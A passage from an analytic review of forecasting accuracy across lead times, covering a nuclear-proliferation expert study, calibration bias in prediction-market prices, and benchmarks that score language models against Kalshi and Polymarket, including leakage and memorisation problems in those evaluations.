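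The nuclear experts did well because they could tell which countries would become declared nuclear powers. At 25 years, they gave those countries an average probability of 72% and the others 9%. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

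Calibration contributed little to the difference between the groups. Across all three lead times, miscalibration added only 0.002 to the experts' score on nuclear weapons and 0.003 to the non-experts'. For each lead time separately, Tetlock and colleagues report only the average bias. Forecasters overall overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by 2 percentage points at five years and 6 points at 25, and were about right at ten. They underestimated border changes by 3 points at five years, 1 point at ten and 3 points at 25. Forecasts with a small average bias can still be poorly calibrated, because overestimates for some countries can cancel underestimates for others.

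The researchers also checked whether each person's forecasts for different lead times were consistent. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years implies

1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25 years

Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this formula requires, as if they had anchored on their first number. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. A forecaster who is well calibrated at five years but adjusts too little will give probabilities that are too low at 25 years. If the five-year forecast was too high, adjusting too little may offset that error at 25 years.

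These results come from very few events. The nuclear questions had ten Yes outcomes across the two years and three lead times, and Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five of them. The 11-step scale was also crude, with no option between 0% and 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0%. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

Sceptics can also object that the questions were easy. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and anyone who read the news could rule out a Swedish or Brazilian bomb. Tetlock and colleagues reply that experts still beat non-experts when only the three countries that became declared nuclear powers count as hard cases. That is a fair defence of their finding about expertise, but it does not show that people can forecast faster-changing subjects 25 years ahead.

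Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 100 years and found that errors in forecasts about borders would match those of a constant 50% forecast soon after year 50. A curve through three points doesn't justify much confidence that far out, and 50% is a weak baseline for such rare events.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one in either period, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance within 50 years (about 30%) and within 100 years (about 40%), but those forecasts don't resolve until 2047 and 2097.

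## How prediction market prices change as resolution approaches

Evaluators often score AI forecasters against market prices, as Yang and colleagues did with Kalshi. This comparison treats the price as the probability that well-informed people would give. But if prices are biased in a predictable direction long before resolution, a forecaster can beat them by correcting for the bias, without knowing anything about the events. This correction would gain nothing against well-calibrated prices. How well an AI system appears to forecast can therefore depend on when the evaluators recorded the price.

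### The calibration slope

Researchers measure this lean with a calibration slope. They convert each price p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit towards 0% and 100%. They then fit a logistic regression to the outcomes:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

The intercept, a, measures whether Yes outcomes are generally more or less common than prices imply. If a is zero and the slope, b, is 1, prices are perfectly calibrated. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and longshots win less often. A slope below 1 means prices are too close to 0% or 100%.

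If the intercept is zero, raising a price's odds to the power of the slope, b, gives the true odds. A price of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. With a slope of 1.5, the true odds are 0.429^1.5, or 0.281, and the probability is 0.281/1.281, or 22%. At the same slope, a price of 70% implies a 78% chance. With a slope of 0.7, a price of 30% implies a 36% chance.

A forecaster can beat the market price just by knowing the slope and correcting for it. If events priced at 30% have a 22% chance of happening, the price has an expected Brier score of 0.178, while a forecast of 22% has an expected score of 0.171. That improvement is a skill score of about 0.04, more than twice what GPT-5 achieved against Kalshi prices in the test by Yang and colleagues.

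### Slopes by subject and time to resolution

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) estimated these slopes from trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The table shows some of the Kalshi results, based on 58.7 million trades at prices between 5 and 95 cents. Le measures time to the contract's close, not to the outcome.

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 3–6 hours | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
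|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the calibration slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 at more than a month before resolution. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. Sports prices are nearly calibrated in the last week but much too close to 50% beyond a month. Weather prices go from too close to 50% to too far from it as resolution approaches. Political prices are too close to 50% at almost all lead times. A week before resolution, a political price of 70% corresponds to about an 83% chance.

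Some of the pattern could arise because different contracts trade at different lead times, so Le repeated the analysis on 2,859 contracts that traded in each of four periods, from under a day to over a month before closing. Political slopes were still well above 1 in every period, and sports slopes still rose with lead time, from 0.89 to 1.37. Crypto and weather slopes became erratic, so their trends may reflect only which contracts run for a long time.

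The effect of lead time also differs between exchanges. Political prices on Polymarket had an average slope of 1.45, but more than a month before resolution the slope was 1.08, compared with 1.73 on Kalshi. Many of the millions of trades concern the same event, which makes the individual slopes less precise. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes is noise.

A biased price can still be informative. Kalshi's political prices had by far the worst calibration of the six subjects but also the best Brier score, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sports. They were too close to 50%, but they separated likely events from unlikely ones well enough to outweigh that bias.

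### The last hours and minutes

Prices can also become poorly calibrated just before a market closes. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of American basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. These markets close when the game ends. Between four hours and half an hour before closing, prices matched outcomes almost perfectly. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope, which is 1 when prices match outcomes, rose to 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for hockey. Hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

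Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing bets overpay for the other side as insurance, but acknowledges that the data can't rule out other causes. However, overpaying for the likely winner would make its price too high, and a slope above 1 means the price was too low.

The study measures time back from the market's close, which may explain much of the pattern. Suppose a hockey team is a goal behind with a few minutes left, and a trader buys its contract for 15 cents. If the team fails to equalise, the game ends on schedule and the trade falls within the last ten minutes. If it equalises, the game goes to overtime, and the same trade usually falls more than ten minutes before the close. Comebacks are therefore mostly missing from the last ten minutes, and trailing teams seem to have had almost no chance. Traders could not have used this pattern, because they didn't know when the game would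 end.

In weather markets, by contrast, late prices overstate favorites' chances. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, examined 2,189 events in which people bet on a city's highest temperature that day. Six hours before the daily peak, temperature ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Longshots were also overpriced, but by less than one point, and mainly 30 to 48 hours before the peak.

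The overall Brier score still kept improving until the last hour, because most prices were outside the overconfident range. A general correction that Qiu and Qiu applied to prices in a later month brought no statistically significant improvement. Betting against the late favourites that month would have returned 51% after fees, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 103%, and the calculation ignores the gap between buying and selling prices.

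### Why tied-up money distorts distant prices

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) had already found excessive caution at long lead times in 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 on Intrade, an early prediction market.

| Price | Share that happened, all markets | Share that happened, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
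| 80% | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The political figures correspond to slopes of about 1.5 and 1.8, close to those Le found on Kalshi two decades later. The bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before a contract expired.

Page and Clemen attribute the effect of lead time to the cost of tying up money. A trader who buys a contract for 50 cents and believes it has a 60% chance of paying $1 expects to make 10 cents. That is a good return if the contract resolves tomorrow, but a poor one if it resolves in five years, because the 50 cents could have earned interest elsewhere.

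This cost pushes prices towards 50% because it deters buyers of Yes and buyers of No unequally. Suppose traders value $1.10 on the payout date the same as $1 now, and Yes costs 80 cents. Buying Yes is worthwhile only for someone who thinks its chance is above 0.80 × 1.1, or 88%. No costs 20 cents, so buying it is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the chance of No is above 0.20 × 1.1, or 22%, which means a chance of Yes below 78%. People with beliefs between 78% and 88% stay out of the market. Most of that range is above the price, so the market loses more potential buyers of Yes than of No, and the price falls. At a price of 20 cents, the market loses more potential buyers of No, and the price rises.

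The bias also persists because waiting for a payout is costly for traders who might profit by correcting it. Page and Clemen tested a simple rule on the later half of their markets: buy contracts priced above 50 cents and sell those priced below. The rule returned 9.55% on average, but the gain disappeared for a trader with a discount rate of 25% a year.

### The settlement discount

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimate the cost of waiting directly. Their starting point is that a contract's price is its probability multiplied by a discount factor:

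P = probability × D(τ), where D(τ) = e^(−rτ)

Here τ is the time until the contract pays out, and r is the annual return that traders require for locking up their money. τ runs until resolution, even if everyone knows the outcome earlier. For example, Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture the town of Kostyantynivka by 31 August 2025. After the deadline had passed, traders were still selling No shares for about 99.9 cents to get their cash a few hours early.

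Dividing by the discount factor recovers the probability, with a cap because no probability can exceed 1:

corrected price = min(1, P/D)

If the interest rate r is 4%, the discount factor D is 0.961 for a payout in one year. A contract priced at 90 cents then has a corrected price of 0.90/0.961, or 94%. At 97 cents, the result is 1.01, which is capped at 100%. On Polymarket's question about whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, No traded at about 96 cents for months. That is roughly the value of a certain dollar a year before it is paid, so the discount can account for the missing 4 cents without a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

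The formula makes sense only for the favoured side. The prices of Yes and No add up to about $1, so if No is underpriced, Yes must be overpriced. Dividing both 90 cents and 10 cents by 0.961 would give probabilities that add up to 104%.

To estimate D, Gebele and Matthes used Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days. They took prices near the top of the range at each lead time, assuming that traders considered those outcomes almost certain. Before correction, contracts at 90 cents or more were underpriced by an additional 1.7 percentage points for every additional 100 days of lead time.

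| Estimate of the discount | Average annual return | Rise in underpricing per 100 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 1.7 points | – |
| Low | 3.1% | 0.9 points | 48% |
| Middle | 4.4% | 0.7 points | 60% |
| High | 6.9% | 0.2 points | 88% |

The reductions were slightly larger when the researchers estimated the discount on one set of events and applied it to another. However, they had excluded markets whose price later reversed sharply. This exclusion removes some favourites that went on to lose, so it may account for part of the underpricing. Some of the estimated discount could also reflect real doubt about the outcome.

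Markets where traders can get money out early provide stronger support for the mechanism. On some Polymarket questions with several possible winners, traders can exchange a bundle of No shares for cash. If candidates A, B and C are running, at least one of "not A" and "not B" must pay out, so a holder of both can take $1 now and keep a Yes share in C. Near-certain prices in these markets stayed closer to $1, as the discounting theory predicts, and the effect was stronger in events with more candidates.

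The correction helps much less outside the range of near-certain prices. In a broader sample, it reduced calibration error by 1% at lead times under 30 days and by 20% beyond 180 days. The Brier score beyond 180 days fell only slightly, from 0.1070 to 0.1063.

Discounting also can't explain why political prices are too close to 50% a week before resolution. At 4% a year, correcting a price of 70% for a week's wait gives a probability of 70.05%, while Le's slope implies 83%. Le suggests that strong disagreement between political traders may keep prices near 50%. On Kalshi, prices were too close to 50% by a wider margin in large political trades than in small ones, but this pattern was not reliable on Polymarket.

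### An experiment with interest payments

If waiting is costly because money earns nothing, paying interest should help. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed for some markets in September 2025. Few long-running markets have resolved since then, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the idea in simulated markets. The traders were copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. Half were instructed to tolerate high risk and half to tolerate medium risk.

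Each market had ten traders with $10,000 each. The event's true probability was either 5% or 95%. The traders did not know this probability, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with it. They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash in a safe asset or a riskier one. Half of the markets would resolve in four days and the other half in two years. Over two years, the safe asset would return 8% and the riskier one 20% on average. Half of the markets of each length paid interest on open positions at the same rate as the safe asset. Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination.

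| Market | Average price error | Share of wealth in the market | Gap between buying and selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% | 1.3 cents |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% | 2.7 cents |
| Four days, with interest | 2.0 points | 74% | 1.1 cents |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait increased the price error by 0.72 points without interest but only 0.12 points with it, an increase 83% smaller. That percentage is uncertain, because the statistical test implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points for the benefit of interest. Interest had a much clearer effect on participation. In the two-year markets without interest, the final price was also further from the traders' own average estimate, so traders were not correcting errors they could see.

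The 0.72-point increase is far smaller than the biases on Intrade or the 6 points that Maresca's theoretical model predicted. Maresca suggests that earlier researchers may have mistaken real uncertainty about distant events for bias, but uncertainty alone doesn't cause miscalibration.

The experiment isolates the effect of waiting, because all the traders received equally good information whatever the market's length. It can't establish how large the effect is among people, because nobody waited two years, no news arrived, and the traders had no other markets to bet on. Maresca also left out cautious traders after a pilot in which they rarely took part, although real markets might lose those same people. Intrade's experience suggests that modest interest may not be enough to remove the bias. It paid a bank rate on balances above $20,000, and its long-range prices were still biased. Page and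 Clemen note that keen gamblers and successful traders may want far more than a bank rate to leave their money idle.

### Beating an early price and beating a late one

Suppose a price is 30% when the true chance is 22%. A trader who buys No for 70 cents can expect to get 78 cents back, a return of 11%. If the market resolves tomorrow, anyone who spots the error has a strong reason to trade until it disappears. If it resolves in two years, a safe investment at 4% a year would earn 8% over the same period, so even traders who know the price is wrong may leave it alone. A forecaster who beats the price shortly before resolution has therefore probably found something that motivated traders missed, while one who beats it long before may only have said what many traders already believed.

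Thin trading weakens the comparison further, because a thinly traded price can be out of date or one at which nobody would trade, although Page and Clemen found no significant link between trading volume and bias. If the best offer to buy is 20 cents and the best offer to sell is 40 cents, a website may display the midpoint, 30 cents. A forecaster who says 22% will seem to disagree with the market, but would not expect to profit from trading at either price.

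Le's slopes for sports show that the timing of the price can matter a lot. Consider a forecaster who knows nothing about sport but adjusts every price by the slope for its lead time. At a price of 30%, the adjustment gives an expected skill score of about 0.08 when the market has more than a month to run, but less than 0.001 when it has 12 to 24 hours left. The long-range slope is lower, at 1.37, for contracts that traded throughout, but the early adjustment still gives a score of 0.02. An AI system that scores 0.02 against sports prices from a month before resolution might therefore have learned only that such prices are too close to 50%, while the same score against prices from the day before would require information that those prices did not reflect.

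## How language models' accuracy changes with lead time

When researchers score the same language models against a prediction market at several lead times, the models do best relative to the market at long lead times. Some are more accurate than the market price weeks or months before resolution, but less accurate shortly before it. Market prices are less reliable far from resolution, so this pattern could mean that the models are good at long-range forecasting, or only that early prices are easy to beat.

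### Following the same events through time

Yang and colleagues' Kalshi benchmark, Prophet Arena, has models forecast each event repeatedly as it approaches. The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, 76% of them in sport. Each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the event's close. An event first forecast 16 days ahead is forecast again at 8, 4, 2 and 1 days, and so on down to a minimum gap. Each time, every model receives the same market data and the same news, which another model finds.

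Both the market and the models became more accurate as resolution approached. Far in advance, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market, but the market later overtook them. Yang and colleagues suggest that models can draw on broad knowledge when there is little news, while traders absorb breaking news faster.

This is also why they drop forecasts made in the last three hours. By then, accuracy depends mostly on who has the latest information. All the models read the same search results, so their late forecasts are a poor measure of how well they reason. Sport makes the problem worse because some markets stay open during a game, when traders can watch the score but models have only the search results. A basketball game lasts about two and a half hours, so the rule removes most forecasts made during play.

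The exclusion makes sense for comparing models with each other, but it favors the models when they are compared with the market. GPT-5 nearly tied with Kalshi prices (0.184 against 0.187) in a comparison that leaves out the hours when traders had their biggest advantage.

Scores also depend on the mix of subjects. In a smaller sample that kept the original mix, GPT-5 scored 0.179 and the market 0.188. When Yang and colleagues cut sport to a quarter of the events, GPT-5 scored 0.128 and the market 0.149. The market may therefore overtake the models at a different lead time for politics or economics than for sport.

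Two other things could explain the models' early lead. First, the models saw the market price and may have improved on it just by correcting its long-range bias towards 50%. In a test on 100 events, models that received only market data did almost as well as models that also received news, so much of their accuracy came from the price. Second, few people trade in a new market, so its early price may reflect little information.

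### The same test with prices hidden

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested the first explanation in *TimeSeek* by hiding the market price from the models. They had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. The markets were split equally among politics, sport, economics, science and finance. For a market of median length (89 days), the five points fall about 88, 67, 45, 22 and 1 days before the close.

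With search, four of the ten models still beat the market price at the first point, only Claude Opus 4.5 did at the second, and none did after that. Copying the price and adjusting it therefore can't fully explain the models' early lead.

The published skill scores make the later decline look steeper than it was, because they measure each model against the market's error, which shrinks as the close approaches. Lee and colleagues report skill at each of five points, along with an overall score that averages the five, weighted by the market's error at each point. The weights can therefore be inferred from the scores. Weights of about 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% reproduce the overall scores of all ten models to within 0.005. The table uses these weights to show Brier scores on a scale where the market's average is 100.

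| Share of market's life elapsed | Market's error | Claude Opus 4.5's error | GPT-5.2's error | Claude's skill | GPT-5.2's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 125 | 137 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 125 | 118 | 137 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 100 | 114 | 134 | −0.14 | −0.34 |
| 75% | 75 | 87 | 120 | −0.17 | −0.60 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 98 | −0.83 | −0.96 |

Both models' errors fell by a little over a quarter over the life of a market, while the market's own error fell by two-thirds. Between the last two points, GPT-5.2's skill fell from −0.60 to −0.96, but the gap between its error and the market's hardly changed (45 and 48).

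Part of the late gap comes from missing news. At the last point, search improved every model's skill by 0.73 to 1.71. At the first point, its effect ranged from -0.08 to +0.21, and GPT-5.2 did better without it. Search still helped much more near the end after adjusting for the market's shrinking error.

Underconfidence may account for some of the rest. Yang and colleagues found that models usually gave eventual winners lower probabilities than the market did, even when the models were given the market price. This lowers skill most when the outcome is nearly certain. Suppose an event has a 97% chance of happening and the market price is also 97%. A model that forecasts 85% has an expected score of 0.044, compared with the market's 0.029. Its skill is −0.49, even though it may have had all the relevant information. If the true chance and the price are both 50%, a forecast of 38% gives a skill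 of only −0.06.

Lee and colleagues favour the second explanation, thin early trading, which is harder to rule out. Half of their markets attracted less than about $35,000 in trades. The models also did best when the price was between 40% and 60%, where seven of the ten beat it. A price in that range can mean that informed traders are unsure, or that hardly anyone has traded. When Claude's forecast differed from such a price by more than 20 points, the forecast was closer to the outcome 81% of the time, compared with only 20% when the price was below 10% or above 90%. Comparing busy and quiet markets at the same lead time would help to separate real uncertainty from a lack of trading.

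Leakage may also inflate the early results. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among their models, but the longest market ran for 337 days, so it must have opened many months before that cutoff. At the first forecast point, a model could have had training data from after the supposed forecast date, while the market price reflected only what traders knew at the time. This advantage would disappear later in the market's life, which matches the pattern the study found.

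Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with 150 markets, luck could account for much of a skill of 0.17. Repeated runs would at least show how much a model's answers vary by chance. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), another benchmark that hides prices, has 12 model configurations forecast the same 230 events on several dates, four times per date.

### What fresh news adds at each stage

A model without news has the same effective lead time at every forecast date, so its accuracy should not improve as the outcome approaches. Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEAF* by asking 16 models about 66 Polymarket questions at six points, from the start of the forecasting period to when 10% of the time was left. Each model answered once with dated news summaries and once without.

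The table shows average scores for three of the models. Lower is better, and the 95% intervals are roughly ±0.08 to ±0.10.

| Time left | Claude Opus 5, no news | Claude Opus 5, news | Gemini 3.7 Flash, no news | Gemini 3.7 Flash, news | Gemma 3 27B, no news | Gemma 3 27B, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.527 | 0.451 |
| 80% | 0.446 | 0.399 | 0.428 | 0.384 | 0.516 | 0.357 |
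| 60% | 0.440 | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.357 | 0.535 | 0.390 |
| 40% | 0.436 | 0.370 | 0.454 | 0.334 | 0.514 | 0.374 |
| 20% | 0.432 | 0.327 | 0.443 | 0.289 | 0.513 | 0.388 |
| 10% | 0.440 | 0.288 | 0.491 | 0.207 | 0.537 | 0.392 |

Without news, the scores stayed roughly flat, as expected from the idea of effective lead time. With news, the two larger models improved steadily. Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, gained from the early news but not from later news. News improved the scores of 13 of the 16 models at the first point and all 16 at the last.

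The intervals are too wide to distinguish one point from the next. Even when Claude's score falls from 0.417 to 0.288, the two intervals overlap. Both scores cover the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more precise.

A bigger problem is that Tan and colleagues asked each model only for the probability of the outcome that happened, so these are not ordinary Brier scores. Suppose five companies could win a contest. A forecaster who gives each company 20% scores 0.64 on the winner. One who would give 60% to any company scores 0.16, although those five probabilities add up to 300%. A model that gives higher probabilities to whatever outcome it is asked about as news accumulates would therefore seem to improve, even if it could not tell the winner from the losers. The flat scores without news are still informative, but the size of the improvement with news is not reliable.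 The scores also can't be compared with the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast gets on ordinary questions.

In the same benchmark, the wording of a question can reverse the effect of lead time. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted hourly temperatures in ten American cities, and its average error rose from 0.78 standard deviations over three days to 0.92 over seven. But when it was asked whether the temperature would go up, go down or stay about the same, its accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. This second question compares the previous day's low with the lowest temperature in the period ahead. A longer period includes more nights that might be colder, so "down" is more likely to be correct.

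### Share prices from one day to six months

Tan and colleagues also asked models whether share prices would rise, fall or stay roughly unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had news. The intervals are about ±2.6 points for the short lead times and up to ±6.4 for the long ones.

| Model | 1 day | 2 days | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9 | 45.7 | 42.3 | 59.8 |
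| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.9 | 44.9 | 35.9 | 49.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.2 | 45.5 | 32.1 | 28.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 20.5 | 26.9 |

At a lead time of one day, the four models' accuracy scores were within about two points of each other, but at six months the highest and lowest were 33 points apart. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest accuracy of the four at the shortest lead time and the highest at the longest.

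This does not show that share prices are easier to predict six months ahead, because the tests differed. The short tests used 30 large companies, while the long ones used 40 smaller, more volatile companies. "Roughly unchanged" meant a move of less than 0.5% in the short tests and less than 5% in the long ones. In Tan and colleagues' breakdown of the long-range task, 53% of outcomes were up, 38% were down and only 9% were roughly unchanged. If the six-month test had the same proportions, someone who always answered "up" would have been right 53% of the time, close to Claude Opus 5's result and well above the other models'. Models that often chose "unchanged" were bound to do badly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash chose it 84% of the time when given no news.

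The long-range samples also contain less information than their size suggests. They consist of 234 monthly forecasts, so their six-month periods overlap, and share prices often rise and fall together. The published intervals are therefore too narrow.

No model predicted the exact price more accurately than assuming it would not change. That assumption was off by an average of 2.5% over three days and 3.6% over seven, compared with 2.6% and 3.8% for the best model.

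Models' memory of their training data can distort long-range stock tests even more than short-range ones. Tan and colleagues repeated the three-way test, without news, on January 2023 to June 2024, a period before the models' training cutoffs, and compared the results with those for October 2025 to April 2026.

| Model and test period | 1 day | 2 days | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
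| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after cutoff | 37% | 41% | 41% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, before cutoff | 67% | 73% | 87% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after cutoff | 38% | 38% | 35% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, before cutoff | 45% | 47% | 75% | 83% |

Testing Claude on old data raised its score by 7 points at a lead time of one day and by 41 points at six months. A likely reason is that many later articles mention a share that doubled over half a year, while few mention how it moved on a single day. However, when there were five possible answers instead of three, Gemini gained more at short lead times than at long ones.

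### A ranking that reverses with lead time

Memory may also explain a result from September 2026. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models tools to look up prices and news for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The models then predicted returns over periods from 1 to 126 trading days (about six months). A forecast in the wrong direction scores 0, and one in the right direction scores higher the closer its size is to the actual return. For example, a forecast of +2% for a stock that rises 4% scores 67 out of 100.

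| Model | 1–10 trading days (232 tasks) | 21–126 trading days (164 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B model trained for the task | 56.4 | 52.3 | 54.7 |
| GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model | 48.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 |

The specially trained model comes first overall only because 59% of the tasks have short lead times. With fewer than about 40%, GLM-5.3 would have come first. Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which scored 45.5 and 48.0 overall, but they do not report those scores separately by lead time.

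GLM-5.3's long-range lead is suspect, however, because the model came out in August 2026, when most of the outcomes were already known, and may have memorised some of them. The trained model can't have done so, because it builds on one that came out in April 2025, just before the first forecast date. GLM-5.3's overall results imply an average of about 64 on tasks from May 2025 to February 2026, but it scored only 28 on tasks from March to June 2026. The later tasks were not harder for everyone, since the trained model lost only 2 or 3 points between the first period and the last, and a simple rule that assumes recent price trends will continue held steady. If GLM-5.3 had memorised some of the earlier outcomes, Tan and colleagues' results suggest this would have helped it most at long range.

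The absolute scores are also too high for both models. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened, and a real forecaster could not know in advance which tasks those were. When they scored all 412 candidate tasks from the last period instead of the 130 they had selected, the trained model's score fell from 54 to 35 and GLM-5.3's from 28 to 19.

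They also criticise general-purpose models for predicting moves that are too small, typically about 40% of the real size. But small forecasts can be accurate. If a share is slightly more likely to rise 10% than to fall 10%, its expected return is close to zero, and a forecaster who reports that number is accurate even though the scoring rule rewards a larger forecast.

### Lead time in a simulated world

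Models cannot answer questions about a simulation's future from memory, because no article about that future can appear in their training data. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests models on a simulated world at seven lead times, from 30 to 210 turns ahead.

For nine selected models, the average Brier score on yes/no questions was 0.205 at the shortest lead time, peaked at 0.287 at the fifth, and was 0.264 at the longest. The last two scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, which suggests that the forecasts were overconfident as well as the questions being harder.

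The models also gave probability distributions for numerical quantities. The error on those questions, measured with a score that extends the Brier score to numbers, rose with each increase in lead time and was 4.8 times higher at the longest lead time than at the shortest. Numerical error can keep growing after yes/no error levels off, because a quantity can keep moving away from its starting value even at lead times where a yes/no question is already close to 50/50.

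The result is good evidence that lead time itself makes forecasting harder for these models, since neither leaked outcomes nor thin markets can explain it. But a turn in a simulation doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days in the real world, so the curve can't show how fast accuracy falls in politics or economics.

### Calibration, and lead times beyond six months

There is much less evidence on calibration than on accuracy. Yang and colleagues' calibration errors combine all lead times, so overconfidence months ahead and underconfidence on the last day could cancel out. Tan and colleagues' scores can't be used to measure calibration, because that also requires forecasts for outcomes that did not happen.

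Their stock tests offer a rough substitute. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate each share's predictability on a five-point scale. One day ahead, its accuracy rose from 35% for shares with the lowest rating to 52% for those with the highest. Six months ahead, it rose from 38% to 64%. The ratings were therefore informative at both lead times. But they are not probabilities, so they do not establish whether events the model calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

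Six months is also the longest fixed lead time in any of these studies. Lee and colleagues include a market that ran for 337 days, but they average its first forecast with those from much shorter markets, one of which lasted two days. These studies therefore provide no accuracy figures for language models a year or more ahead, and extending their curves that far would be risky. The early advantage over Kalshi is measured against prices that may be biased or based on little trading, and a model could keep beating them at longer lead times while its own forecasts got steadily worse.

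## Freeze dates and short horizons in ForecastBench

ForecastBench may eventually show how accurately language models forecast a year or more ahead, but most of its long-range forecasts have not resolved yet. When a new AI system joins the main leaderboard, its scores come only from forecasts made less than two months before the outcome, while the superforecasters' scores include forecasts made a year ahead.

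### A round from start to finish

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a new round every two weeks, with 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, on a schedule described in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds). The institute draws the questions ten days before the deadline and records the price of each market question. It publishes the questions at the start of the due date, and teams have until midnight to submit. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ten days leave time to survey human forecasters and that the short submission window makes it harder for AI teams to game the test.

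Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Forecasters give one probability for each question, however long it has left to run. The round of 28 September 2025 included one question that ended two days later, about casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan, and another about whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

The institute creates dataset questions by filling templates with data on subjects such as armed conflict, interest rates and share prices. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities per question, for dates between 7 days and 10 years after the due date. The table covers the round of 10 May 2026.

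| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | The institute draws the questions and records market prices |
| 10 May | It publishes the questions, and teams submit forecasts |
| 17 May | The 7-day forecasts come due |
| About 20 May | New systems appear on the preliminary leaderboard |
| 9 June | The 30-day forecasts come due |
| 29 June | New systems join the main leaderboard |
| 8 August | The 90-day forecasts come due |
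| 6 November | The 180-day forecasts come due |
| May 2027 | The one-year forecasts come due |
| May 2029, 2031 and 2036 | The three-, five- and ten-year forecasts come due |

Entrants on the main leaderboard receive the recorded market prices, and dataset questions come with a recent value of the data series. Both usually date from the day the institute drew the questions. A model that relies on them is forecasting ten days further ahead than the nominal lead time, so its 7-day forecasts are in effect 17-day forecasts. On some questions, such as the one about the temperature in Mont-de-Marsan, it also lacks the starting value. Entrants on the main leaderboard may search the web for newer information.

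### Which forecasts have resolved

The institute updates the scores every night as outcomes come in. A new system appears on the preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits. Only the 7-day forecasts have come due by then, so a system's first ranking measures how well it predicts data series one week ahead.

These early rankings can change quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below them. Good Judgment calls such leads noise in a small sample. Lead time may also have contributed to the change. A system's 30-day forecasts come due in the weeks after it first appears, and a system can be better at one week than at one month.

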